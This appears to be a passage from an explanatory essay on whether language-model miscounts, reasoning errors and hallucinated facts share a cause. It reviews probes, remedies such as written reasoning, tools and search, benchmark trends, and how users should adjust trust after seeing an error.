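
The difference in results may come from what the probes had to detect. Orgad and Azizian used the models' own answers. The five kinds of statement came mostly from Google's Gemini, and Llama only processed them. A model that can recognise "Water boils at 100°C at sea level" as true may have a general signal for statements it can judge, but it can't apply that signal reliably to a birthday it never learned, or to a sum it got wrong without any internal sign of the error.

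Probes trained on the five kinds of statement did little better than chance when a model changed its answer to agree with a user, with an AUC of about 0.55. A probe trained on all the datasets together also did well on these cases, which Ying and colleagues take as evidence that a more general direction exists.

That last step is open to doubt, because a joint probe can be several separate probes added together. Suppose direction *f* detects false facts and direction *m* detects wrong calculations. A probe with the weights f + m gives an answer the score

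(f + m) · h = f · h + m · h

If the second term is nearly constant among factual answers, the probe ranks those answers as *f* alone would. If the first term is nearly constant among calculations, the probe ranks them as *m* alone would. Azizian and colleagues found something close to this when a probe trained on all seven datasets at once did about as well as the sum of the seven separate probes. Addition does not explain the transfer between Ying's five kinds of statement, though, because each of those probes was trained on only one kind.

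### Changing the signal

If a general direction causes errors, shifting a model's activations along it should change how often the model is right. Ying and colleagues tried this on Llama 3.1 8B with 1,024 factual questions, measuring the ratio of the right answer's probability to that of a plausible wrong answer. Shifts along most of the specific directions raised this ratio, by about 5 per cent on average. The same shift along the general direction lowered it by about 7 per cent.

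These effects were small, and smallest on questions where the model initially favoured the wrong answer. This may be partly because the general direction also reflected the data on agreeing with users, which have little to do with recalling facts. Still, the experiment doesn't support the idea that one truth signal controls errors in general. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may just be a combination of specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect the output.

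### A detector trained on reasoning that finds false facts

The best evidence for a signal shared between reasoning and facts comes from *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction*. Its detector uses how a model's vector changes from layer to layer, roughly where the vector ends up, and which way it points in six middle-to-late layers. The researchers trained the detector on multiple-choice reasoning questions, then had it pick the one true statement in each of several sets.

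The table shows how often each method picked the correct option with Llama 3.1 8B. In the first three sets, from the FACTOR benchmark, each false option differs from the true one by a single fact, and guessing would be right about a quarter of the time. The VitaminC task is to check a claim against a piece of evidence. The last column shows the results without a detector, when the option to which the model assigns the highest probability is chosen.

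| Factual test | Linear probe | Changes between layers only | Full detector | Most probable option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTOR, Wikipedia | 30.0% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 57.9% |
| FACTOR, news | 31.2% | 44.9% | 58.2% | 72.3% |
| FACTOR, expert topics | 55.5% | 50.8% | 69.5% | 74.6% |
| VitaminC | 62.3% | 57.6% | 67.1% | 65.1% |

The full detector beat the other two on every set, and the result held for two larger models, Qwen2.5 14B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. This weakens the claim that signals of correctness never transfer between skills. An ordinary linear probe would have missed most of the transfer on the first two sets, so some earlier failures to find transfer may have been due to the probe.

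But the model's own probabilities did better than the detector on three of the four sets. The detector could be using the same information as those probabilities, as Orgad and colleagues suspected of their transferred probes. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the detector did about 18 percentage points better than the probabilities on reasoning questions.

One training set, ARC-Challenge, also tests facts. It consists of school science questions, so a detector that learns to spot wrong answers there has probably already learned something about false facts. The study included no arithmetic benchmark, and the detector only chose between prewritten answers.

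The researchers also point out that factual and reasoning answers fall into the same regions of the model's internal space, defined by 128 codes that the detector learned. But when they used only the region to predict whether a FACTOR answer on an expert topic was right, their predictions were correct 76.1 per cent of the time. Always predicting "wrong" would be correct 75 per cent of the time, so on that set, shared regions are weak evidence of shared errors.

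### Does a joint detector show a joint cause?

Using one detector on several tasks can still reveal different causes of error. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) applies one framework to trivia, arithmetic word problems and questions about a passage. The model answers each question six times, then answers a simplified version to test what it can do without the distracting material.

For a trivia question, the researchers remove the background text. If the model keeps giving the same wrong answer with the text but strongly favours the right one without it, they attribute the error to the text distracting the model. They don't take a repeated wrong answer alone as proof that the model has learned a false fact. For a word problem, they remove the story and leave only the chain of calculations, with the results blank. A model that completes the chain correctly but fails the original problem can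 do the arithmetic, so its error must come from turning the story into calculations or from carrying them out while working through the story.

Simplified questions could likewise separate the DEEPSEEK, birthday and car-wash errors, even if one detector flagged all three.

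## Whether a remedy for one failure helps with the others

Remedies can help test whether these failures have the same cause, because a remedy that removed a common cause would reduce miscounts, faulty inferences and invented facts together. The four common remedies are letting a model reason in writing, giving it a calculator or a way to run code, connecting it to web search, and training a larger model.

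### Gains and losses from written reasoning

Writing out steps helps a great deal with counting, since three models became almost perfect at it once they listed the items first. *Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on harder problems by having two open reasoning models, Qwen3 and InternS1, answer both immediately and after their usual chain of thought. The problems came from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions that require both knowledge and inference.

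To find the point at which a model first had the right answer, they also cut each chain of thought after every line, added a sentence saying that the answer was now clear, and let the model give its answer.

| Model and test | Right when answering immediately | Right after usual reasoning | Right at some point | Right at some point but wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% | 33.3% |
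| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% | 22.1% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% | 20.3% |

Reasoning raised accuracy by 19 to 33 percentage points, but the models also lost many right answers they had already reached, which Caldarella and colleagues call harmful overthinking. Stopping at the first right answer would have avoided this, but that requires already knowing the right answer.

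Some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses. Qwen3's chains of thought on GPQA had about 125 lines on average, so the method gave the model many chances to pick the right one of four options. Luck is a poor explanation for AIME, where the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999. But it has only 30 problems, so the AIME percentages are uncertain.

Caldarella and colleagues had another AI model classify 4,842 cases in which models that also process images changed a right answer to a wrong one. The usual causes were faulty logic and misread images. Calculation errors were not the most common cause for any model on any test. In one case, a model correctly answered that krill would decline if gulls disappeared from a food web, then switched its answer to herring, even though it explained that herring would increase. Qwen3 and InternS1 did the same on some text-only questions, as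 the table shows, but the researchers did not classify the causes of those changes.

These results do not fit well with noise that simply builds up over a long calculation. Stopping the image models as soon as an answer had stayed the same for five lines cut their chains of thought by about half. It also raised the share of questions on which a model lost a right answer from 10.1 to 18.4 per cent, perhaps because some models would have recovered if they had continued. Written reasoning can therefore remove one kind of error and allow another.

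### Reasoning models and simple facts

In 2025, OpenAI reported that its new reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, hallucinated much more than the older o1 on PersonQA, an internal test. According to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI report claims its latest models hallucinate more*, o4-mini hallucinated in 48 per cent of its responses, three times o1's rate. Size may explain part of o4-mini's result, because a smaller model has less room to store facts. All three are reasoning models, so comparing them cannot show how reasoning itself affects hallucination.

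*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed work published up to June 2025. It concluded that reasoning models do better than ordinary models on complex tasks but can hallucinate more on simpler ones, including short factual questions. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) compared twelve models on three tests and found the same after large-scale reinforcement learning or training on long chains of thought.

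The effect also appears in long answers. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) compared two reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on six tests of factual precision, which is roughly the share of claims in an answer that are true. Precision was 51.4 per cent for Qwen-2.5-32B and 38.3 per cent for the reasoning model QwQ-32B. QwQ gave more detail, which creates more opportunities for error, but the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 hallucinated more than DeepSeek-V3 while giving less detail.

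It is unclear how much of this comes from the written steps and how much from the training. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) kept each model the same and varied how long it reasoned. In 93.1 per cent of the cases where Grok-3 mini stopped giving a false answer after more reasoning, it declined to answer rather than giving the right answer. By contrast, 95 per cent of gpt-oss-20b's new false answers at higher effort were to questions it had previously declined. In both models, longer reasoning mainly changed whether the model answered, and did little to supply missing facts.

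*PhantomBench* (2026) also found higher hallucination rates in reasoning models, but gpt-oss-20b hallucinated less at its medium reasoning level than at its low one. The two results for this model suggest that the effect of longer reasoning depends on the questions. They also make it unlikely that length alone explains why reasoning models hallucinate more.

Training may also contribute to hallucination. Reinforcement learning can make models less likely to abstain, as the experiments on rewards for "I don't know" showed. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that models trained only on example responses or only with reinforcement learning tend to hallucinate more. Combining the two can reduce hallucination, but researchers still disagree about whether models trained with both hallucinate more than ordinary models.

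Current system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, do not settle whether a remedy for one failure helps with the others. In its card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5 when it has to answer from memory. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. Because this compares two successive models, it does not isolate the effect of reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives almost no details about the company's internal hallucination test, not even the number of questions, according to Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy in Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026).

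### What calculators, code and search can supply

A calculator can only work out results that its inputs determine. A short program can count the Ds in DEEPSEEK exactly because the prompt contains all the letters, but no calculation on the prompt can produce Kalai's birthday, because his name does not determine the date.

Code also seems to help a model carry out a long procedure, as in Lawsen's Tower of Hanoi programs, but the model first has to choose the right procedure. A program could correctly calculate that walking 50 metres at 5 kilometres per hour takes 36 seconds, but if the model has overlooked that the car must come along, this result only makes the wrong advice look better supported.

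Search has the opposite strengths. It can supply a published birthday, but for a miscount the necessary information is already in the prompt. A search might find the number of Rs in "strawberry", because people have discussed that question so often, but no page is likely to give the number of items in a list a user has just written. The model would still have to count them, with search results added to its input.

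Some false statements survive both remedies. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking organisation asked five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. The answers were usually right, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish report on the test. One question was how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of the year. On 4 August, Gemini gave this figure:

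14,526 − 2,316 = 12,210

The first number was the total up to 1 August, and the second was the number of arrivals in July. Gemini had evidently obtained recent figures, and it subtracted them correctly. But the result covers January to June plus 1 August, so it is wrong as a figure for the first half of the year. A calculator would have given the same result. To avoid the error, Gemini would have had to check that the dates matched.

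Search should help more with another error from the test. On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. A current news page would have contained the right name. These are single errors from everyday use, so they do not show how much search reduces false answers overall.

### Larger models and the combined evidence

The effect of model size is the hardest to interpret, because larger models often also have newer training. Ait Hou and colleagues tested three Qwen 2.5 models and found that the larger ones counted lists of common words more accurately. But Kirichenko and colleagues found that size hardly helped models decline questions without a definite answer.

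Anthropic's models improved on a related test, in which the question contains a false premise. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's system card for Mythos Preview, gives honesty rates of 56.7 per cent for Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model, 76.0 per cent for Opus 4.6 and 80.0 per cent for Mythos Preview. The models also differ in age and training, so size may not explain the improvement.

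The table collects the best recent evidence for each remedy. A dash marks missing evidence.

| Remedy | Counting and arithmetic | Logic | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | Lists: 97–100% right in three models (2026). AIME: 25% → 58% for Qwen3 (2026) | GPQA, which also tests knowledge: 37% → 56% for Qwen3, with right answers lost on 22% of questions (2026) | Precision: 51% for an ordinary model, 38% for its reasoning counterpart (2025) |
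| Calculator or code | — (exact if the model sets up the task correctly) | Tower of Hanoi: nearly all programs correct, but few trials (2025) | — (cannot supply a missing fact) |
| Web search | — (the information is already in the prompt) | — | Chatbots usually right on 22 everyday questions; effect of search not isolated (2026) |
| Larger model | Lists of common words: 58% → 70% → 86% for Qwen 2.5 with 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters (2026) | — | Hardly more abstention on questions without a definite answer (2025) |

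Written reasoning is the only remedy that has been tested on all three kinds of error, and its effects differ in direction. This is evidence against a single cause, but it comes from different models and methods. The counting result comes from comparing two prompts on the same model, while the factual result comes from comparing models with different training. A better experiment would test one model on all three kinds of question, with and without each remedy, and record wrong answers separately from refusals.

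### Mathematics and facts since 2025

Progress over time provides another comparison. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. When the set appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of its original 50 problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43 problems, a result that OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98 per cent.

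The correction makes the two scores harder to compare. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) addressed errors in 42 per cent of problems across all FrontierMath tiers. Even if 42 per cent of the original Tier 4 problems had been faulty, 58 per cent would have been sound, and the best model solved only about 5 per cent. Most of the rise is therefore probably real. Access to code can also affect mathematics scores, so an exact comparison would need the same tools on both dates.

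Factual recall has also improved. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* contains 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. A right answer earns a point, a wrong answer loses a point and declining to answer earns nothing. The net score runs from −100 to 100. In October 2026 the company released version 1.1, which leaves out questions that had become too easy, so its scores are not directly comparable with earlier ones.

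| Date and version | Highest net score | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025, original | 4.8 (Claude 4.1 Opus) | — |
| Spring 2026, original | 33 (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) | 57% (GPT-5.5) |
| September 2026, original | 44 (GPT-6 Astra) | 67% (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| October 2026, version 1.1 | 54 (Gemini 4 Carbon) | 68% (Claude Fable 5.1) |

These results measure recall. An assistant with search could look up many of the answers, so its error rate in use may be quite different. Results are similar on SimpleQA Verified, another recall test, where Mythos Preview answered 70.2 per cent of the questions correctly, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*.

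The net score combines knowledge with willingness to answer. Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate *h*, which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not right. If *A* is the share of right answers, then

net score = A − h · (1 − A)

In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Fable 5.1 has an accuracy of 68 per cent and a net score of 46. It therefore answered about 22 per cent of the questions wrongly, so its hallucination rate *h* is about 69 per cent. Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11 per cent. By the same formula, it answered about 59 per cent of the questions correctly and about 5 per cent wrongly. Fable gave more correct answers, but Carbon gave far fewer wrong ones because it declined to answer more often.

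A model with little factual knowledge can also have a low hallucination rate. On the original test, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1 per cent, with only about a billion parameters. Stronger models often combine broad knowledge with a high hallucination rate. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* reports that GPT-5.5 recalled more facts than its rivals but also gave wrong answers more often. Earlier, Gemini 3 Pro Preview had an accuracy of 54 per cent and a hallucination rate of 88 per cent, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*.

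In 14 months, models went from answering almost none of the mathematics questions correctly to answering almost all of them, while the best models still fail to answer about a third of the factual questions correctly. This is consistent with separate causes, since a model can practise mathematics on problems with checkable answers, but practice can't teach it a fact it has never read. The evidence is weak, though, because percentages on the two tests aren't directly comparable, and version 1.1 deliberately keeps the questions that are still hard for models.

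Other errors have also faded at different speeds. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* describes an analysis, first reported by Nature, of 50 known quirks of language models. The researchers reran the original prompts on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Nearly half of the quirks had mostly disappeared, after about 16 months on average. Models now almost never invent academic references, but three other tendencies have become stronger, including a preference for their own writing. The analysis has not been peer reviewed, and few of the reported quirks are miscounts or faulty inferences.

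### Benchmark scores that rise together

Defenders of a single cause can point out that a model that does well on one test usually does well on others. Gemini 4 Carbon leads both AA-Omniscience and the Intelligence Index, a combination of nine tests, which are both run by Artificial Analysis. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026), it scores 59 on the index, one point more than Claude Opus 5.5, which is also second on AA-Omniscience. It would be surprising for models to improve on so many tests at once if miscounts, bad inferences and false facts had nothing in common.

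The way the index is calculated explains some of this agreement, but not all of it. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives AA-Omniscience a weight of 15 per cent in the index, so a model that recalls more facts automatically gets a higher general score.

Statisticians describe such a pattern with a general factor, a single number *g* for each model that helps to predict all its scores:

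score of model *i* on test *j* = λⱼ · gᵢ + eᵢⱼ

Here λⱼ measures how strongly test *j* depends on the factor, and eᵢⱼ is the part of the score the factor does not explain. If the scores and *g* are on a standard scale and the unexplained parts are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their λ values. For example, if λ is 0.9 for a mathematics test and 0.8 for a factual test, the correlation between them is 0.72.

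The factor summarises the correlations without explaining them. In children, height and vocabulary are correlated because both increase with age, but giving a child growth hormone would not teach them any words. Similarly, a company with a larger budget can buy more text and more mathematics practice problems. Its models would then do better on tests of both factual knowledge and mathematics, even if the text improved only their factual knowledge and the problems improved only their mathematics.

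Researchers could test whether counting and factual recall share a mechanism by changing one part of a model and seeing whether both kinds of error change. They could also compare models after controlling for general ability. If counting and recall shared a mechanism separate from general ability, a model that counts unusually badly for its general ability should also recall facts unusually badly for that ability.

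Some models don't fit the general pattern. Fable 5.1 scores ten points lower than Carbon on the Intelligence Index but answers more factual questions correctly. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes Claude Opus 5 as more prone to hallucination than Fable 5, an earlier model from the same company. There could still be a general factor, but it cannot explain these differences.

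## How far one kind of error should change trust in the rest

A user who sees an assistant miscount the letters in a word may wonder whether to believe the citation in its next answer. Even if the two errors have separate causes, the miscount is a reason to trust the citation less if models that count badly also tend to get more facts wrong, because the user is then more likely to be using one of the weaker models.

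### What one miscount implies

Suppose a user has one of two models and considers each equally likely. The better model gets 5 per cent of facts wrong and the worse one 25 per cent, so the user should expect 15 per cent of facts to be wrong. Suppose also that the better model miscounts one word in ten and the worse model every second word. After one miscount, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the user has the worse model:

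P(worse | miscount) = (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 5/6

The expected share of wrong facts is now 5/6 × 25% + 1/6 × 5%, or about 22 per cent. But if both models miscount equally often, a miscount does not help tell them apart, and the expected share stays at 15 per cent. The table adds two other cases.

| How often the worse model miscounts | How often the better model miscounts | Expected wrong facts after a miscount | Expected wrong facts after a correct count |
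|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 25% | 12% |
| 50% | 10% | 22% | 12% |
| 50% | 50% | 15% | 15% |
| 10% | 50% | 8% | 18% |

Someone who thinks all errors have one cause will expect something like the first two rows, and someone who thinks the causes are unrelated will expect the third. However, separate causes can also produce the second row, because a company with a large budget may improve both counting and factual recall. The last row is also possible, since DeepSeek-R1 counted letters that DeepSeek-V3 miscounted but hallucinated more than V3 in long answers. Between these two models, a correct count would be weak evidence of less reliable facts.

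The inference works only because the user does not know which model it is. If the user already knows how often the model gets facts wrong, a miscount adds little. It may still show that the assistant answered without written steps or code, which is a reason to recheck a sum from the same conversation but not a birthday. A miscount is more relevant to a citation when the user told the model to give a number only if it knew the answer, as Kalai and colleagues did. It then suggests that the model answers when it is unsure and may also make up a reference.

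The same reasoning applies to a model that solves a set of mathematics problems without a mistake. If the better model does this 80 per cent of the time and the worse one 40 per cent, a perfect score lowers the expected share of wrong facts from 15 to about 12 per cent. That share is an average over all kinds of facts, and a biography of an obscure person contains the hardest kind. If the better model gets 80 per cent of those facts wrong and the worse one 90 per cent, a perfect score lowers the expected share only from 85 to about 83 per cent.

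### How people generalise from a model's answers

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of how people generalize from a model's answer on one question to its likely performance on another. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in subjects such as law, mathematics and logic.

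For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, participants did not change their estimates. The researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to predict when they would. It predicted a change 46 per cent of the time after a wrong answer and 32 per cent after a right one. Both figures are probably too high, because the researchers had deliberately collected many pairs that changed people's minds. The predictions also depended on the subject. For example, a right answer about a television sitcom hardly affected expectations about arithmetic.

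People therefore already limit their inferences to tasks that seem related, but those tasks may not be equally easy for a model. Participants who saw Llama 2 70B correctly work out which position a footballer was playing became more confident that it would solve an almost identical problem, but it got that one wrong.

To measure the cost of such mistakes, Vafa and colleagues scored the predicted beliefs with the formula

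score = y · b + α · (1 − y) · (1 − b)

Here *y* is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, *b* is the person's belief that it will be right, and α is the weight on wrong answers. A person who weights wrong answers this way should use the model only when *b* is at least α/(1 + α). For a threshold of 95 per cent, α is 19, which is also the penalty for a wrong answer under a confidence target of 0.95. GPT-4 scored best of eight models at a threshold of 50 per cent but worst at 99 per cent, because people expected too much of it. The scores at 99 per cent differed little, ranging from 0.379 to 0.392, and all eight models are now out of date.

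People may also judge a model by what they find easy. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) used 414 school mathematics problems. ChatGPT 3.5 was right 82 per cent of the time and people 67 per cent. How hard a problem was for people was unrelated to whether ChatGPT solved it. Participants still expected ChatGPT to do worse on the harder problems, and they lost more confidence in it when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one.

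In a second experiment, parents saw useless answers from a chatbot that gives parenting advice. Some answers were close to the topic, such as advice on where to install a car seat when the question was which brand to buy. Others were unrelated, such as advice on baby food. Parents had rated both kinds as equally useless, but the unrelated answers reduced trust by 75 per cent more. A miscounted letter is similar, since hardly any adult would make that mistake.

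Later evidence on this point is mixed. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 577 people saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. One, three or five attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, and would receive 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. It was 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 after errors on complex ones, a difference that may be due to chance.

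Errors on simple diagrams lowered participants' expectations of how useful AI would be more than errors on harder ones did, though this was a secondary measure. The experiment varied difficulty within a single task, so it does not show how seeing an AI miscount changes people's trust in its factual claims.

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) measured how far trust in an assistant carried over from one task to the next. Their 240 participants used one simulated assistant for three tasks in varying order. It was right 30 per cent of the time about grammar, 60 per cent about travel plans and 90 per cent about pictures. Participants whose trust was 10 percentage points higher at the end of one task expected 3 to 4 points more of the assistant at the start of the next. This may be partly because some people are more optimistic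 about AI in general. But the assistant's actual accuracy in the previous task also predicted expectations when the researchers left participants' stated beliefs out of the analysis.

If good models tend to be good at many things, an error on one task is a reason to trust a model less on others. Biswas and colleagues consider any such carry-over irrational because the tasks are unrelated, which is too strict in that case. In the example where the two models miscount 50 and 10 per cent of words, one miscount raises the expected miscount rate from 30 to 43 per cent and the expected share of wrong facts from 15 to 22 per cent. The expected share of wrong facts therefore rises 5 points for every 10-point rise in the expected miscount rate. For someone who does not know how the assistant's abilities are related, carrying over 3 or 4 points for every 10 could be reasonable.

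It becomes a mistake when people keep doing it after seeing that the abilities differ. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing evidence that they aren't. Participants in the 2026 experiment also revised their beliefs within each task only about half as much as Bayes' rule requires. Someone who underreacted as much to the miscount would expect about 18 per cent of facts to be wrong instead of 22.

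### Can a reader tell which answers are wrong?

Users have reason to draw inferences from a miscount because they cannot reliably tell which of a model's other answers are wrong. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to read a model's explanation and estimate the probability that its answer was right. These estimates distinguished right from wrong answers only slightly better than chance, with an AUC of 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal confidence, which participants did not see, had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78.

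Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their judgements improved when the wording matched the model's internal confidence, so that low-confidence answers included "I am not sure". Most participants lacked expertise in the subjects, and the models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o) are old, but the result still shows that a fluent explanation is a poor reason to believe an answer.

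Models also make errors on easy questions. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) found that questions that are easy for people are also easier for models, but that larger models with more post-training still made errors at every level of difficulty, including the easiest. In a press release, AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, Schellaert said that having users correct the errors is not a solution, because people rely too much on models and fail to recognise wrong results. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the study does not measure current error rates, but it is still a reason not to assume that a model will answer correctly because a question is easy.

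More recent models still give little warning in their wording that an answer may be wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, on 142 factual questions in May 2026. Each model received every question twice, once in full and once with a key detail missing. One question asked which tribe Geronimo was a chief of, and the incomplete version asked only about "this chief". The models asked for clarification or declined to answer in 33.7 per cent of the incomplete cases. When they did answer an incomplete question, they were wrong 52.0 per cent of the time, compared with 39.1 per cent for the full questions.

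Two of the researchers rated how much doubt each answer expressed, and 75.3 per cent of the wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". The model hedged its wrong answers to incomplete questions about as often as its other wrong answers, even though it had to guess what the incomplete questions were about.

Answers with a hedge were wrong 64.0 per cent of the time, compared with 40.2 per cent for answers without one. But the AUC was only 0.56, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. In about 70 per cent of pairs of one wrong and one right answer, either both contain a hedge or neither does, so hedges cannot be used to tell them apart. A user who believed only answers without a hedge would be wrong about 40 per cent of the time, compared with about 44 per cent for a user who believed every answer.

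These error rates are weak evidence of how often models err in everyday use. Half of the questions were deliberately incomplete, many of the others came from a test designed to provoke false answers, and 14 referred to answer options that the models could not see. The models ran with their reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. The study also included no proprietary models and no counting or reasoning tasks. Its finding about wording is more useful, because it shows that a model can answer a factual question in the same tone when it is guessing.

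### Checks for each type of output

The wording of an answer is a poor guide to whether it is correct, so a user has to check the content. The right check depends on which kind of error is likely. The table combines the evidence on how each kind of error arises with the remedies that work for it.

| Output | Likely fault | Does the answer show it? | Check | Where the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
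| Count or sum | The model combines digits wrongly, or has the right count internally but outputs another number | No | Run code or use a calculator | The program counts or adds the wrong things |
| Long calculation | A slip in one step, which later steps carry forward | Only if the steps are written out | Redo it in code, or work backwards from the result | The inputs or the method are wrong |
| Argument | An overlooked condition or an invented premise | Often, if the reader compares it with the question | Compare each premise with the question and look for a counterexample | The reader overlooks the same condition |
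| Obscure fact | The model never learned the fact and guesses | Rarely | Find an independent source | No source exists, or the source is wrong |
| Citation | The work does not exist, or does not support the claim | Rarely | Open the work and find the passage | The user checks only that the title exists |

The checks for numbers are the most reliable, but they cover only the calculation. When Gemini gave a wrong figure for arrivals in small boats, the subtraction was correct but the dates did not match, so a calculator would have confirmed the wrong answer. Working backwards is often quicker than repeating a calculation. For example, multiplying GPT-4's supposed factors of 9,677 shows at once that they are wrong, though not whether 9,677 is prime.

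An argument is harder to check because the mistake may be something the text leaves out. In the car wash example, the reader has to notice that none of the reasons for walking mentions the car. The written steps may also differ from how the model reached its answer, as they did when Claude explained how it had done addition. Checking the steps can still show whether the argument holds, but not whether the model will make the same mistake next time.

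A formal verifier can check a mathematical proof, but not whether someone translated the original problem into formal language correctly. According to Communications of the ACM, such tools also have to be adapted to each application and are a poor fit for chatbots.

For an obscure fact, asking the same model again can reveal a guess, as it did when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays. Getting the same answer each time proves much less, since Mistral named the wrong Welsh town 29 times out of 30. Connecting the assistant to a collection of documents helps, but its answers still need checking. According to Communications of the ACM, these systems store passages as points in a mathematical space and look for points close to the question. If several passages lie close together, the system may retrieve the wrong one, such as the entry for someone with a similar name.

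A citation can be wrong because the work doesn't exist or because it doesn't support the claim. A user can check whether the work exists by searching for its title. But models now almost never invent academic references, according to the analysis that UA.News described, so the existence of a cited work is little evidence that it supports the claim. A user can check that only by reading and understanding the relevant passage, which they may be unable to do if it is behind a paywall or they don't know the field.

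### Distrusting everything or trusting by task

Another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux allows a rough comparison of these two policies. Participants chose between a person and ChatGPT for two sets of mathematics problems, labelled blue and green. On the blue problems, which were easy for people, people were right 78 per cent of the time and ChatGPT 66 per cent. On the green ones, people were right 23 per cent of the time and ChatGPT again 66 per cent. With equal numbers of both, the policies give these results:

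| Policy | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Never use ChatGPT | 50.5% |
| Always use ChatGPT | 66% |
| Use ChatGPT only for the green problems | 72% |
| Use ChatGPT only for the blue problems | 44.5% |

Trusting the model task by task works best here, and complete distrust does over 20 percentage points worse. The participants could see the labels and had 60 trials to learn from, but many still chose the same option for both sets. When the researchers gave ChatGPT a name and a human-like way of presenting its answers, 34 per cent of participants used it for everything and 55 per cent made the best choice. When it was presented as a neutral "black box", the figures were 15 and 73 per cent. Thinking of a model as a person with a general level of ability seems to make it harder to trust it task by task.

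Without the labels, a user would have to sort the problems. If the user sorts a share *c* of each set correctly, the expected percentage of correct answers is

72c + 44.5(1 − c)

This exceeds 66 only if *c* is above about 78 per cent. A user who sorts less accurately would do better to use ChatGPT for everything. These figures apply only to one old model and one set of problems, but they show that deciding whether to trust a model task by task can be worse than treating all tasks the same way if the user is bad at telling the tasks apart.

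Real questions can be hard to sort. The car-wash question seems to be about distance, and the question about small boats needs both recent facts and a subtraction. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that people often judge an AI's ability from a few interactions and cannot fully eliminate the resulting misjudgements.

Letting the model filter its own answers would avoid the sorting, but it discards many right answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviewed methods that use a model's confidence to separate right factual answers from wrong ones, and found AUROCs mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. In its example, reducing the error rate from 25 to 5 per cent means discarding more than half of the right answers. Out of 100 answers, 75 of them right, the user would keep at most about 37 right ones and 2 wrong ones.

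A user who cannot tell the types of task apart can still consider what a mistake would cost. If a check always finds the error, it is worth making when

expected error rate × cost of an undetected error > cost of the check

At an error rate of 15 per cent, checking is worthwhile only if an undetected error would be at least 6.7 times as bad as having to do the check. At 22 per cent, the threshold is about 4.6 times. The miscount in the first example therefore changes the decision only when the ratio lies between these two values. If a check takes one minute, a mistake that would waste five minutes is worth checking for after the miscount but not before. A wrong dose of a medicine is worth checking for either way.
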